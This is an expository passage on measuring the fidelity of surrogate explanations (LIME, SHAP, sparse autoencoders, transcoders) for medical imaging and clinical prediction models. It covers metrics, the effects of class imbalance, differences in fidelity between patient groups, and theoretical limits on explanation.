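A map can show where a network responds without showing what it responds to. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate local surrogate for each of three features an eye doctor would name: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divided each of 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public data sets, into about seven patches, then made 50 copies of each photograph with some patches blacked out. Two systems rated the three features in every copy: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed written question about the photograph.

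Given the list of blacked-out patches, the surrogates predicted how much each rating would change. Mollapour and colleagues compared linear formulas with boosted trees and tried two measures of the distance between a copy and the original photograph.

| Surrogate | Distance measure | R² for MedSAM | R² for the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | cosine | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Linear | Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.36 |
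| Boosted trees | cosine | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Boosted trees | Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.51 |

For MedSAM, the choice of distance measure mattered about as much as the choice between a linear and a tree-based surrogate. Every surrogate imitated the vision-language model less well than it imitated MedSAM. For blood vessels in one data set, the weighted R² was only 0.05.

The high R² of 0.85 may partly reflect memorisation, because boosted trees can nearly memorise 50 copies. Their performance on held-out copies is a fairer test. In a separate experiment on one photograph, Mollapour and colleagues changed the contrast and simulated blinking. The held-out R² for the optic disc sometimes fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average every time.

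Surrogates with high fidelity could also highlight the wrong parts of an image. For lesions in one data set, they matched MedSAM with an R² of 0.89, but their AUROC for identifying the patches that contained lesions was 0.18, far worse than guessing. Adding a hospital logo to the photograph made the explanations of MedSAM's vessel ratings highlight mostly different patches.

Neither system was making a diagnosis, so the surrogates explain the conditions under which MedSAM reports a lesion. A separate network that diagnoses eye disease might not use lesions at all, and explaining its diagnoses would require fitting surrogates to its output as well.

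### More readable parts inside the network

Some researchers now imitate a network's internal steps instead of its final output. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers z that a network computes for an image and rewrites it as a much longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero. *EXPOSE* (2026) does this for tissue samples, turning 768 numbers into 3,840. The training minimises

$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

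where ẑ is the original list as rebuilt from h. Like the objective for an ordinary surrogate, this adds a mismatch to a penalty for complexity. A pathologist can then look at the tissue samples that give one entry its highest values and try to name what they have in common.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the representations of two image networks. Across 32 settings for each network, R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for BiomedParse and from 0.65 to 0.84 for DINOv3. The best sparse versions kept 90% and 93% of the networks' performance on downstream tasks. The researchers also ran the method on a network with random weights, where R² reached 0.915 but downstream AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.65. A high R² therefore does not show that the learned features are meaningful.

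These two medical studies rewrite the numbers a network has produced but leave its layers unchanged. Transcoders replace the layers themselves, though so far on ordinary images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the replacements had an R² of at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but only about 0.86 in some of the middle ones. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced one of the main components in all 12 layers of the image network CLIP. Accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the altered network gave a different top answer for almost 10% of images. In a hospital, the readable network would be explaining a diagnosis for those patients that the original network did not make.

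### What imaging studies check

Published studies rarely test explanations this closely. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that offered some explanation of a model's output. None formally tested the explanation's fidelity. In 56, the researchers checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation pointed to a reasonable part of the anatomy. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method, while LIME appeared in two studies. Only one study measured clinicians' trust, and two tested their model on data from another institution.

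In other fields, many studies offer no explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found an explanation method in 40 of 213 studies. The radiology review cites an older count of 490 deep-learning studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and one formally measured their quality.

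### Open language models standing in for closed ones

Many language models are available only through a vendor's interface, so outsiders can't inspect their weights. One option is to study an open model that gives similar answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open models surrogates, although these models were not fitted to the closed models' outputs.

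The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. A sentence's attribution was the change in a model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" when that sentence alone was removed from the passage. The measure of agreement between two models was the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's numbers are an exact rescaling of the other's.

The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions but 0.45 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.17. Two models can therefore agree on the answer while relying on different parts of the text.

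Part of the gap arises because two competent models will both give high scores to most questions whose answer is yes and low scores to most whose answer is no, which alone produces a high correlation between their predictions. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the median correlations were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among those whose answer was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43. So the attributions agree moderately at best, and the overall correlation for predictions overstates how similar the models are.

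Attention patterns describe how strongly a model weights each part of the text as it computes. The open models had closely matching patterns, with a median similarity of 0.90, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions.

An open model was most useful when one sentence clearly settled the question. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, it picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate when to rely on its guess.

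This matters to a hospital that buys a model from a vendor. Suppose the vendor's model and an open one both flag a patient's notes for a possible clot in the lung, but the open model relies on a sentence about a swollen leg, while the vendor's model relies on the fact that a doctor has already ordered a scan. The vendor's model would be of little use for patients whose doctors have not yet thought of a clot, and an explanation taken from the open model would hide this problem. The study used general questions, so agreement on clinical notes could be better or worse, but a hospital has no reason to assume that it is good.

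The safer approach is to test the vendor's model directly, by removing a sentence from the notes and running the model again. This needs only the model's outputs, but vendors can limit access to those. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models because their interfaces did not return probabilities. Without probabilities, a hospital can see whether an answer flips but will miss smaller changes. Mollapour and colleagues had planned to include Gemini in their retinal study but dropped it when their many altered photographs apparently triggered the provider's safety or usage limits. A hospital that intends to run such tests should get permission for them in the contract.

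## How fidelity is measured, and for whom it is low

A hospital that can query a network can check a surrogate's fidelity by running both on the same patients' data and comparing the outputs. Researchers summarise that comparison in several ways, and a surrogate can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. An average over all patients can also hide a group for whom the surrogate's outputs differ greatly from the network's.

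### Comparing decisions and scores

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, give formulas for the two simplest measures. Decision fidelity is the share of patients for whom both models make the same decision, such as alert or no alert. Score fidelity is one minus the average distance between their scores:

$$F_{\text{decision}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_f(x_i)=\hat y_g(x_i)\big],\qquad F_{\text{score}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big|$$

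Here ŷ is the decision that a model's score leads to, and the bold 1 counts one for each match and zero otherwise.

For a local surrogate, software such as LIME reports R² on the perturbations:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where π is the weight of each altered copy and f̄ is the weighted average of the network's outputs. For a global surrogate, the same formula applies with real patients in place of copies and equal weights.

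The example network shows how much these measures can differ. The table compares three surrogates on the network's eight patients: the linear formula, the tree that ignores age, and a constant that gives every patient the average risk of 0.275.

| Surrogate | Same decision, threshold 0.5 | Same decision, threshold 0.22 | Score fidelity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
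| Tree | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Constant | 75% | 25% | 0.80 | 0 |

Decision fidelity depends on the threshold and ignores how far apart the surrogate's and network's scores are. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as a match, while 0.49 and 0.51 do not. Score fidelity has a misleadingly high baseline, since a constant surrogate, which gives every case the same score, still gets 0.80 despite explaining nothing about the network.

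R² correctly gives a constant surrogate a score of zero, but it also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across the altered copies of a patient's record, a surrogate with a typical error of 0.05 gets an R² of 0.94. If the network is nearly flat around the patient, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a surrogate with a typical error of 0.01 gets an R² of zero, even though that error is too small to matter clinically. R² also measures fit only on the altered copies, some of which describe impossible patients.

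None of these measures uses patients' outcomes, so a high value is compatible with poor predictions, as with Eshbaugh's surrogate for insurance costs.

### The rare-outcome trap

Most clinical alerts are for uncommon events, which makes decision fidelity easy to misread. Suppose a network flags 300 of 10,000 patients. A surrogate that flags nobody agrees with the network on 97% of patients. Another surrogate flags 240 of the 300, plus 360 patients the network does not flag. This second surrogate is far more informative about the network, but agrees with it on only 95.8% of patients.

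Score fidelity can also be high for a surrogate that misses every flagged patient. If the network gives flagged patients a risk of 0.60 and everyone else 0.02, a surrogate that returns 0.02 for everyone has a score fidelity of 0.98. Its R² is only −0.03, because it captures none of the variation in the network's scores.

A surrogate that never raised an alert would agree with DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest network, on 92% of the Korean hospital's admissions.

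Two other shares are more informative for a rare alert. The first is the share of the network's flagged patients whom the surrogate also flags, which is 0% for the surrogate that flags nobody and 80% for the one that flags 600 patients. The second is the share of the surrogate's flags that match the network's, which is 40% for the surrogate that flags 600. Researchers can also calculate an AUROC that treats the network's flagged patients as the positive cases. A surrogate that gives every patient the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, however rare the alert is.

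### LIME and SHAP on four healthcare data sets

In July 2026, Qureshi and colleagues applied these measures to four public datasets of tabular patient data. For each dataset, the original model was a random forest of 100 trees, not a deep network. They chose it because it had the best average rank among five candidates. The last column of the table compares how LIME and SHAP ranked the top inputs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

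| Data set | Records | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity | SHAP decision fidelity | LIME–SHAP rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.832 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.16 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.66 |

For retinopathy, LIME's score was off by 0.17 on average, and its decision matched the forest's for only 54% of patients. Always giving the forest's more common decision would match for at least 50%.

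The likely reason is the forest's low confidence. It classified only 68% of retinopathy patients correctly, so many of its scores were probably near 0.5, where an error of 0.17 can easily reverse a decision. LIME's average error was larger on the diabetes data, at 0.21, but the forest classified 99% of those patients correctly and probably gave most of them scores near 0 or 1. The retinopathy explanations therefore have higher score fidelity than the diabetes ones but much lower decision fidelity.

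SHAP had a score fidelity of 1.000 on all four data sets because its attributions add up to the forest's score by construction. Qureshi and colleagues say this should not count as an empirical win over LIME. They attribute the slight shortfall in decision fidelity on the retinopathy data to rounding at the threshold.

The low correlations between rankings are more troubling for a clinician. On the retinopathy data, LIME and SHAP explained the same forest's predictions for the same patients, but their feature rankings were almost unrelated. The study used a single random seed, so it does not show how much LIME's rankings vary between runs.

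Both fidelity measures also compare the models only at the patient's own values, which is a weak test of a local surrogate. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) spread LIME's altered copies of each patient's record very widely, and the surrogate's score still matched the original model's for nearly every patient. LIME gives distant copies almost no weight, so the surrogate can match the model at the patient's own values even when its coefficients poorly describe the model's behavior for nearby patients.

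Qureshi and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that produces an if-then rule covering the patient and reports the rule's precision, which is the share of covered cases that get the same decision from the original model. Precision needs to be reported with coverage, the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions. With a target precision of 95%, the breast cancer rules had about two conditions and covered 22% of cases. The retinopathy rules needed about 14 conditions and covered only 1%, which makes each rule close to a description of one patient.

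### Removing inputs in order of importance

The deletion and insertion tests that Lee and Kim used on image maps work for any explanation that ranks inputs. The deletion score is the network's average output as the program removes one input after another:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

where x^(k) is the patient's data without the k highest-ranked inputs. Lower is better. The insertion score is the same kind of average as the program restores the inputs, so higher is better.

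For the example patient with all three findings, removing lactate, then blood pressure, then age gives risks of 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.26. Removing age first gives 0.70, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, which average 0.39. A lower average is better, so the test correctly favors removing lactate first. But the score depends only on the order of removal, so LIME's coefficients of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.05 and SHAP's attributions of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05 score the same, although they attribute different effects to lactate.

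How a fidelity test removes parts of an image can matter more than which explanation is being tested. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps, not surrogates, for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they removed patches by painting them black, random order gave a deletion score of 0.355 (lower is better), and the six methods that explain a particular diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358. On that evidence, the heat maps were hardly better than chance. When they instead made the network skip the patches in its calculations, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

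The network can skip patches of an image because it is a transformer, which processes each image as separate patches. Networks whose input is a table of laboratory results usually can't skip inputs this way. The MRI network was also right for only 57% of test scans. Explanations of an inaccurate network can still be faithful, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

### Comparing two explanations

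A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs by a different route. To check for this, researchers can explain both models with the same method and compare the results, for instance by the overlap between their k most important inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(f)\cap T_k(g)|}{k}$$

where T_k is the set of top inputs. DFKI, a German AI research centre, calls this kind of agreement internal fidelity. Another option it lists is to compare the two models' counterfactuals. If similar changes to a patient's data reverse both decisions, the decision boundaries probably lie close together.

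A surrogate can match a network's explanations without matching its outputs. When the baseline is a patient with no findings, the example patient's SHAP attributions are the same for the network and the linear surrogate, although the two models' predicted risks differ by 0.10. The overlap between the models' top inputs can also understate their similarity. If the network uses haemoglobin and the surrogate uses haematocrit, their top inputs differ even though the two measures carry nearly the same information.

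### Explanations when the disease is rare

Class imbalance means that one outcome greatly outnumbers the other in a dataset. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, studied it in UK primary care records with 8,412 lung cancer cases and 1,390,070 people without the disease. They drew training sets of 13,460 people, with the share of cancer cases ranging from half down to the 0.6% in the original data. On each set they trained boosted trees, a random forest and a small neural network.

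They then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for the same 100 people and compared each model's top ten inputs with those of the same type of model trained on balanced data. For models trained at the original 0.6%, fewer than 10% of the listed inputs had the same rank in both lists. This was true of both explanation methods and all three types of model.

The ranking measure is so strict that agreement falls to 0% if the first input drops out of the list and the other nine each move up one place. The set with 0.6% cancer also had only 82 cases, and two models trained on different samples of that size might disagree almost as much.

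More importantly, the study measured consistency between different models, not fidelity to any one of them. A faithful explanation should change when the model changes. The neural network trained on balanced data gave current smokers the highest risk, as expected, while the one trained at 0.6% gave it to former heavy smokers, and faithful explanations should reveal that difference.

Rai and colleagues argue that rare outcomes can also mislead LIME when it explains a prediction for a single patient, because the original model gives most altered copies of the patient's record a risk near zero and the surrogate mainly learns what low-risk patients look like. For one lung cancer patient, LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 with the balanced boosted trees to 0.01 with the imbalanced ones. Some of that fall reflects the lower risks that the second model predicts for everyone.

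Balancing the training data can make explanations look more sensible, but it also inflates the predicted risks, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that uses a model trained on the original data can't use explanations from one trained on balanced data, because they describe a different model.

### Differences between women and men in intensive care

In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues asked whether surrogates match the original model equally well for different groups of people. They used data on income, law-school students, criminal reoffending and 21,139 intensive care patients. On each data set, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, leaving out sex or race. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP, additive models and small trees, then tested the explanations on people held out from training.

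The table shows the results for predicting death among intensive care patients. The AUROC columns are in percentage points, and their positive cases are the patients the original model flagged. SHAP is missing because it matches each patient's score by construction, so its differences are zero.

| Original model | Surrogate | AUROC overall | Difference between sexes, AUROC | Difference between sexes, decision fidelity |
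|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LIME | 84.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Logistic regression | Additive model | 99.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | Tree | 84.6 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Neural network | LIME | 92.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | Additive model | 90.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Neural network | Tree | 73.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The tree that imitated the logistic regression had the largest difference between the sexes, 8.1 points. The logistic regression's own AUROC for predicting death differed by only 3.6 points. The problem barely shows in decision fidelity, which differed by 1.2 points, because the logistic regression flagged only 4% of patients and the two models agreed on most of the rest.

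Fidelity depends heavily on the type of surrogate. A logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs, and an additive model can copy that sum almost perfectly for both sexes. A small tree can only approximate it with a few steps.

The difference can also be small when fidelity is poor for everyone. The tree that imitated the neural network had a difference of 3.0 points, but its overall AUROC was only 73.4.

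Much of the 8.1-point difference may be due to chance. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 2,100 patients, and the logistic regression would have flagged around 85 of them. If the sexes were about equally represented, a standard formula gives an uncertainty of roughly five points either way. Balagopalan and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.8 over five repeats, but the logistic regression's results did not vary between repeats, which suggests that the test patients were the same each time. If so, the standard deviation reflects variation in the tree's fit and does not show how much the difference would change with other patients.

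Among the neural networks, the law-school data showed the largest differences in AUROC, 5.2 to 6.6 points between racial groups. With LIME, decision fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below the average. The smallest group did not always have the lowest fidelity, although in the intensive care data the global surrogates were always less faithful for the less common sex.

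Limiting an explanation to a few inputs tended to widen the differences in fidelity. This affected SHAP too, since its attributions no longer add up to the score when some are left out. A hospital that shows only the top five reasons should measure the fidelity of those five.

### How a surrogate can misstate a network's fairness

Auditors sometimes examine a surrogate to judge whether a network treats groups differently. One measure they use is the demographic parity difference, the average output for one group minus the average for another. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a surrogate distorts this measure by exactly the difference between its average errors on the two groups.

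To see why, write the surrogate's output as g = f + e, where e is its error for each patient. Averaging over women and over men and subtracting gives

$$\bar g_{\text{women}}-\bar g_{\text{men}} = \big(\bar f_{\text{women}}-\bar f_{\text{men}}\big) + \big(\bar e_{\text{women}}-\bar e_{\text{men}}\big)$$

The errors are signed, so an overestimate for one patient can cancel an underestimate for another. Equal score fidelity is therefore no protection. For the example network and its linear surrogate, suppose that women and men have different mixes of findings and that half of the patients in every row are over 75.

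| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raised lactate nor low blood pressure | 10% | 60% |
| Exactly one of the two | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |
| Network's average risk | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Surrogate's average risk | 0.275 | 0.155 |
| Score fidelity | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The network predicts the same average risk for women and men. The surrogate overestimates the risk of patients with exactly one finding, most of whom are women, and underestimates everyone else's. An auditor who read only the surrogate would conclude that the network rates women's average risk 12 percentage points higher than men's. With a different mix of patients, the same errors could hide a real difference between the network's predictions for women and men.

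In the intensive care data, the tree's average error differed between the sexes by 1.9 points, while the logistic regression's demographic parity difference was 1.4 points. If both figures come from the same kind of output, the tree would show a difference of either 3.3 points in the same direction or 0.5 points in the opposite direction. Auditors can easily avoid this problem by calculating the averages from the network's own outputs, without a surrogate.

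### What retraining repaired

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the differences in fidelity between groups by changing how they fitted the surrogates. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the linear formula once, finds the altered copies for which the formula and the original model give different decisions, and fits the formula again with more weight on those copies. This method does not require data on anyone's sex or race.

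With neural networks as the original models, this reduced the differences in AUROC on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on the income data passed even a lenient significance test. For trees, the researchers repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not help consistently, and it made the results worse for the tree that imitated the logistic regression model on the intensive care data.

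After the intensive care network was retrained to make its predictions more equal between the sexes, the difference in AUROC fell from 1.8 to 0.6 points for the additive surrogate but rose from 3.0 to 4.1 for the tree. Changes this small could be noise, but a fairer network evidently does not ensure a surrogate that is equally faithful for both sexes.

A simulation in the same paper suggested that larger differences in fidelity lead to larger differences in how often people make correct decisions. This is little evidence about clinicians, because the researchers assumed that a poor explanation lowers the chance of a correct decision from 93% to 90% when the model is right, and they took some of their figures from an experiment on beer reviews.

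### Later tests of group differences

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes comparing groups on the stability of their explanations as well as on fidelity. A doctor who finds explanations reliable for one group and erratic for another may use them mainly for the first.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of such differences by applying LIME to simulated people and to the income data, not to patients. Having few people from one group in the training data mattered little. In the simulations, the difference in decision fidelity for a neural network that did not use group membership was 0.19 points whether the group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

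The effect was much larger when the same input had a different meaning in each group. For example, a haemoglobin level of 125 g/L is low for a man but normal for a woman. When the simulated contrast was strong, the difference in decision fidelity reached 27.6 points for a neural network without the group variable and 5.9 points for one with it. Removing sex from a clinical network to make it fairer might therefore make its explanations less equally faithful for men and women. However, the simulation used only a few variables, and in real records other measurements often reveal a patient's sex.

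*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026), a clinical test of heat maps rather than surrogates, examined three types of network that distinguish malignant from benign lesions on mammograms. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many cancers do, and can hide them. The brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others.

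About half of that gap disappeared after Jaheen adjusted for differences between the cases. Cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well. The remaining 7.6-point gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

A map can miss the cancer and still be faithful if the network relied little on the cancer. When Jaheen replaced the cancer in the images with surrounding tissue, the networks' scores fell less for dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the cancer there, and a faithful map should show that. A separate removal test found no significant difference in fidelity between dense and other breasts after adjustment.

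### What a study should report

Studies that offer a surrogate as an explanation should measure its fidelity on patients whose data were not used to fit it. For a local surrogate, this also means drawing new altered copies, because of the risk of memorisation seen in the retinal study. Studies should also report the fidelity of a surrogate that gives every patient the same answer, so that readers can see how much agreement is possible without distinguishing between patients.

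Balagopalan and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity separately for each group of patients. Reports should also include each group's average signed error, because it determines whether the surrogate misstates the network's fairness. The mammogram study shows why evaluators should check case mix before attributing low fidelity to the explanation method.

Fidelity matters most near the decision threshold. Suppose a network gives 900 of 1,000 patients scores close to 0 or 1, and the surrogate makes the same decision for all of them. If it agrees with the network on only half of the other 100, decision fidelity is still 95%, but the surrogate is no better than a coin toss for the patients whose care is most likely to depend on a small change in the score. A study can show this by calculating decision fidelity separately for patients whose scores are within, say, 0.05 of the threshold.

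Researchers using methods that sample at random need to run them repeatedly on the same patient and network, and report the range of each coefficient alongside the average fidelity. Repeated runs do not show how much the results depend on which patients were in the test set, but researchers can measure this by resampling the patients, as Jaheen did 2,000 times. When an alert is rare, they should state how many flagged patients each group contained, since an AUROC based on 40 of them can shift several points by chance.

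## What has been proved about the limits of surrogate explanations

Measuring fidelity shows how well one surrogate matches one network on the patients tested, but not whether a better method would work on every network. Since 2022, several groups have proved theorems about that question, and most of the answers are negative. However, the theorems cover every possible network, and networks trained on clinical data may be easier to explain.

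### Eight methods, one kind of fit

Han and colleagues showed that eight common explanation methods all fit a linear formula to the original model near one case. The methods differ only in how they define "near" (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the mismatch that the fit minimises (the loss).

| Method | How it alters the patient's data | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches inputs off, favouring copies close to the patient | outputs |
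| KernelSHAP | switches inputs off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one input at a time | drops in output |
| C-LIME | adds random amounts to the inputs | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random amounts to the inputs | slopes |
| Plain gradient | adds vanishingly small amounts | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scales all inputs together, from zero to their actual values | slopes |
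| Gradient × input | scales all inputs by a fraction just below 1 | slopes |

The gradient methods are a surprise here, because their software doesn't fit anything. SmoothGrad adds noise ξ to the patient's data x many times, computes the gradient (the slope of the output for each input) and averages the results. But an average is also the value with the smallest mean squared distance from the numbers that go into it:

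$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\xi)\big] = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x+\xi) - w\big\|^2$$

SmoothGrad therefore returns the coefficients w of the linear formula whose slopes best match the network's. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme.

Two methods that use different neighbourhoods can give different explanations for the same patient without either being wrong. This may account for some of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP on the retinopathy data.

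### The "no free lunch" theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the original model is itself simple. Let d be the worst error of the best formula in G, the set of simple formulas:

$$d(f,G) = \min_{g\in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

The theorem states that even if a surrogate fits the network closely throughout one neighbourhood of a patient, the same patient has another neighbourhood where the surrogate's largest error is at least d. The proof starts with the input, anywhere in the data space, where the surrogate's error is largest. That error is at least d, because even the best formula has an error of d somewhere. The straight line from the patient to that input is the new neighbourhood.

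No linear formula can keep its largest error on the example network below 0.10, and the global linear surrogate's largest error is exactly 0.10. The very narrow LIME surrogate for the patient with all three findings matches the network exactly for every patient with raised lactate, low blood pressure or both, but it is 0.40 too low for patients with neither.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because the second neighbourhood can be arbitrarily large and can include patients who could not exist. A surrogate might therefore satisfy the theorem and still work for every realistic patient nearby. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and reaches the related result that an explanation much simpler than the model must make errors.

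### A rule for choosing a method

Since no neighbourhood suits every question, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that the explanation should recover the original model if that model is a linear formula.

Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the risk for each unit of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 3. Methods that add small random amounts to the inputs return 0.02. Methods that set inputs to zero, or scale them towards zero, return 0.06, the coefficient multiplied by the patient's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, plain gradients or C-LIME for continuous measurements, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for yes/no inputs. None of the eight methods meets the requirement for inputs with several separate levels, such as a pain score.

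I would not call 0.06 wrong, since it correctly gives lactate's contribution compared with a lactate of zero.

The rule is also hard to apply to a clinical table that mixes measurements with yes/no findings, and it tests methods on linear models, where explanations are least needed.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of fidelity. Han and colleagues explained a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy by country, then altered the inputs that each explanation had ranked as unimportant. If the ranking is good, altering these inputs should leave the output almost unchanged. Methods that switch inputs off or scale them did best when the researchers set those inputs to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise instead. If a study reports only one such test, its choice of test partly determines which method does best.

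### When an explanation is informative

An explanation can be faithful and still give a clinician no new information. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case of an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction. They call an explanation informative only if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be.

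Suppose a network uses only lactate and gives a risk of 0.30 to a patient whose lactate is 3. The explanation is the slope at that point, 0.05 per unit. If the reader knows that the network's risk is a straight-line function of lactate, the risk at a lactate of 5 must be 0.40. If the function could be any smooth curve, it could have that slope at 3 and then bend sharply, giving a risk of 0.05 or 0.95 at 3.1. The slope rules out some curves, but the remaining ones can give almost any risk to patients with other lactate values.

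To make this exact, Günther and colleagues compare two sets of functions. The first, F_predict, contains every candidate that gives this patient the known score. The second, F_explain, contains only those that also produce the same explanation. They measure each set by its Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

We draw n patients at random and toss a coin for each, setting σ to +1 for heads and −1 for tails. We then look for the function in the set that best follows the tosses, with high outputs for heads and low ones for tails. The more flexible the set, the better its best function can follow the tosses. The explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict).

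By this definition, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, meaning one with a well-defined slope everywhere. This is true even if the model always stays very close to a straight line, because small, rapid wiggles can produce any slope at the patient's exact values.

Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP looks safer because it uses outputs from much more of the data space. Apart from the model's overall average output, a patient's attributions depend only on the outputs for altered copies of the patient's record that keep at least one original value. A deep enough tree can put other patients in tiny leaves that contain none of those copies, and can output anything there without changing the attributions.

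The same result holds for additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP gives the height of each curve correctly, so its attribution for a lactate of 3.0 is right, but that attribution provides no information about the attribution at 3.1.

### What restores the information

One remedy is to know that the model is simple. SHAP becomes informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, given enough sample points in the definition. Gradients become informative if the slopes have a limit and can't change too fast. If β is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, the lactate example gives

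$$\big|f(3+t) - (0.30 + 0.05t)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

With β = 0.02, the risk at a lactate of 5 must lie between 0.36 and 0.44. With β = 0.5, it could be anything from 0 to 1, although the risk at 3.2 must still lie between 0.30 and 0.32. Under the theorem, the slope counts as informative in both cases. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, which a hospital would need to know.

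The other remedy is to guarantee that an explanation holds over a region of inputs, not just at a single point. An if-then rule is informative even for decision trees of unlimited size if it holds for every case it covers, but not if it holds for only 95% of them. SHAP also becomes informative if the developer guarantees that the attributions stay nearly constant over a region. For example, if a model has three inputs and each attribution stays within 0.05 of its value for a given patient, the score stays within 0.15 of that patient's score, because the attributions add up to the score minus a fixed average. If the patient's predicted risk is 0.70, everyone in the region has a predicted risk between 0.55 and 0.85.

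In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) used heart-disease data to compare each patient's SHAP values with those of the 50 most similar patients. They used tree models, not deep networks. In a random forest of unlimited depth, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

Boosted trees with three levels gave mixed results. For one patient, the attributions for age roughly matched the effect of varying age directly. For another, the attributions rose with age among similar patients, but raising that patient's own age lowered the predicted risk, so a doctor looking only at the SHAP plot would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

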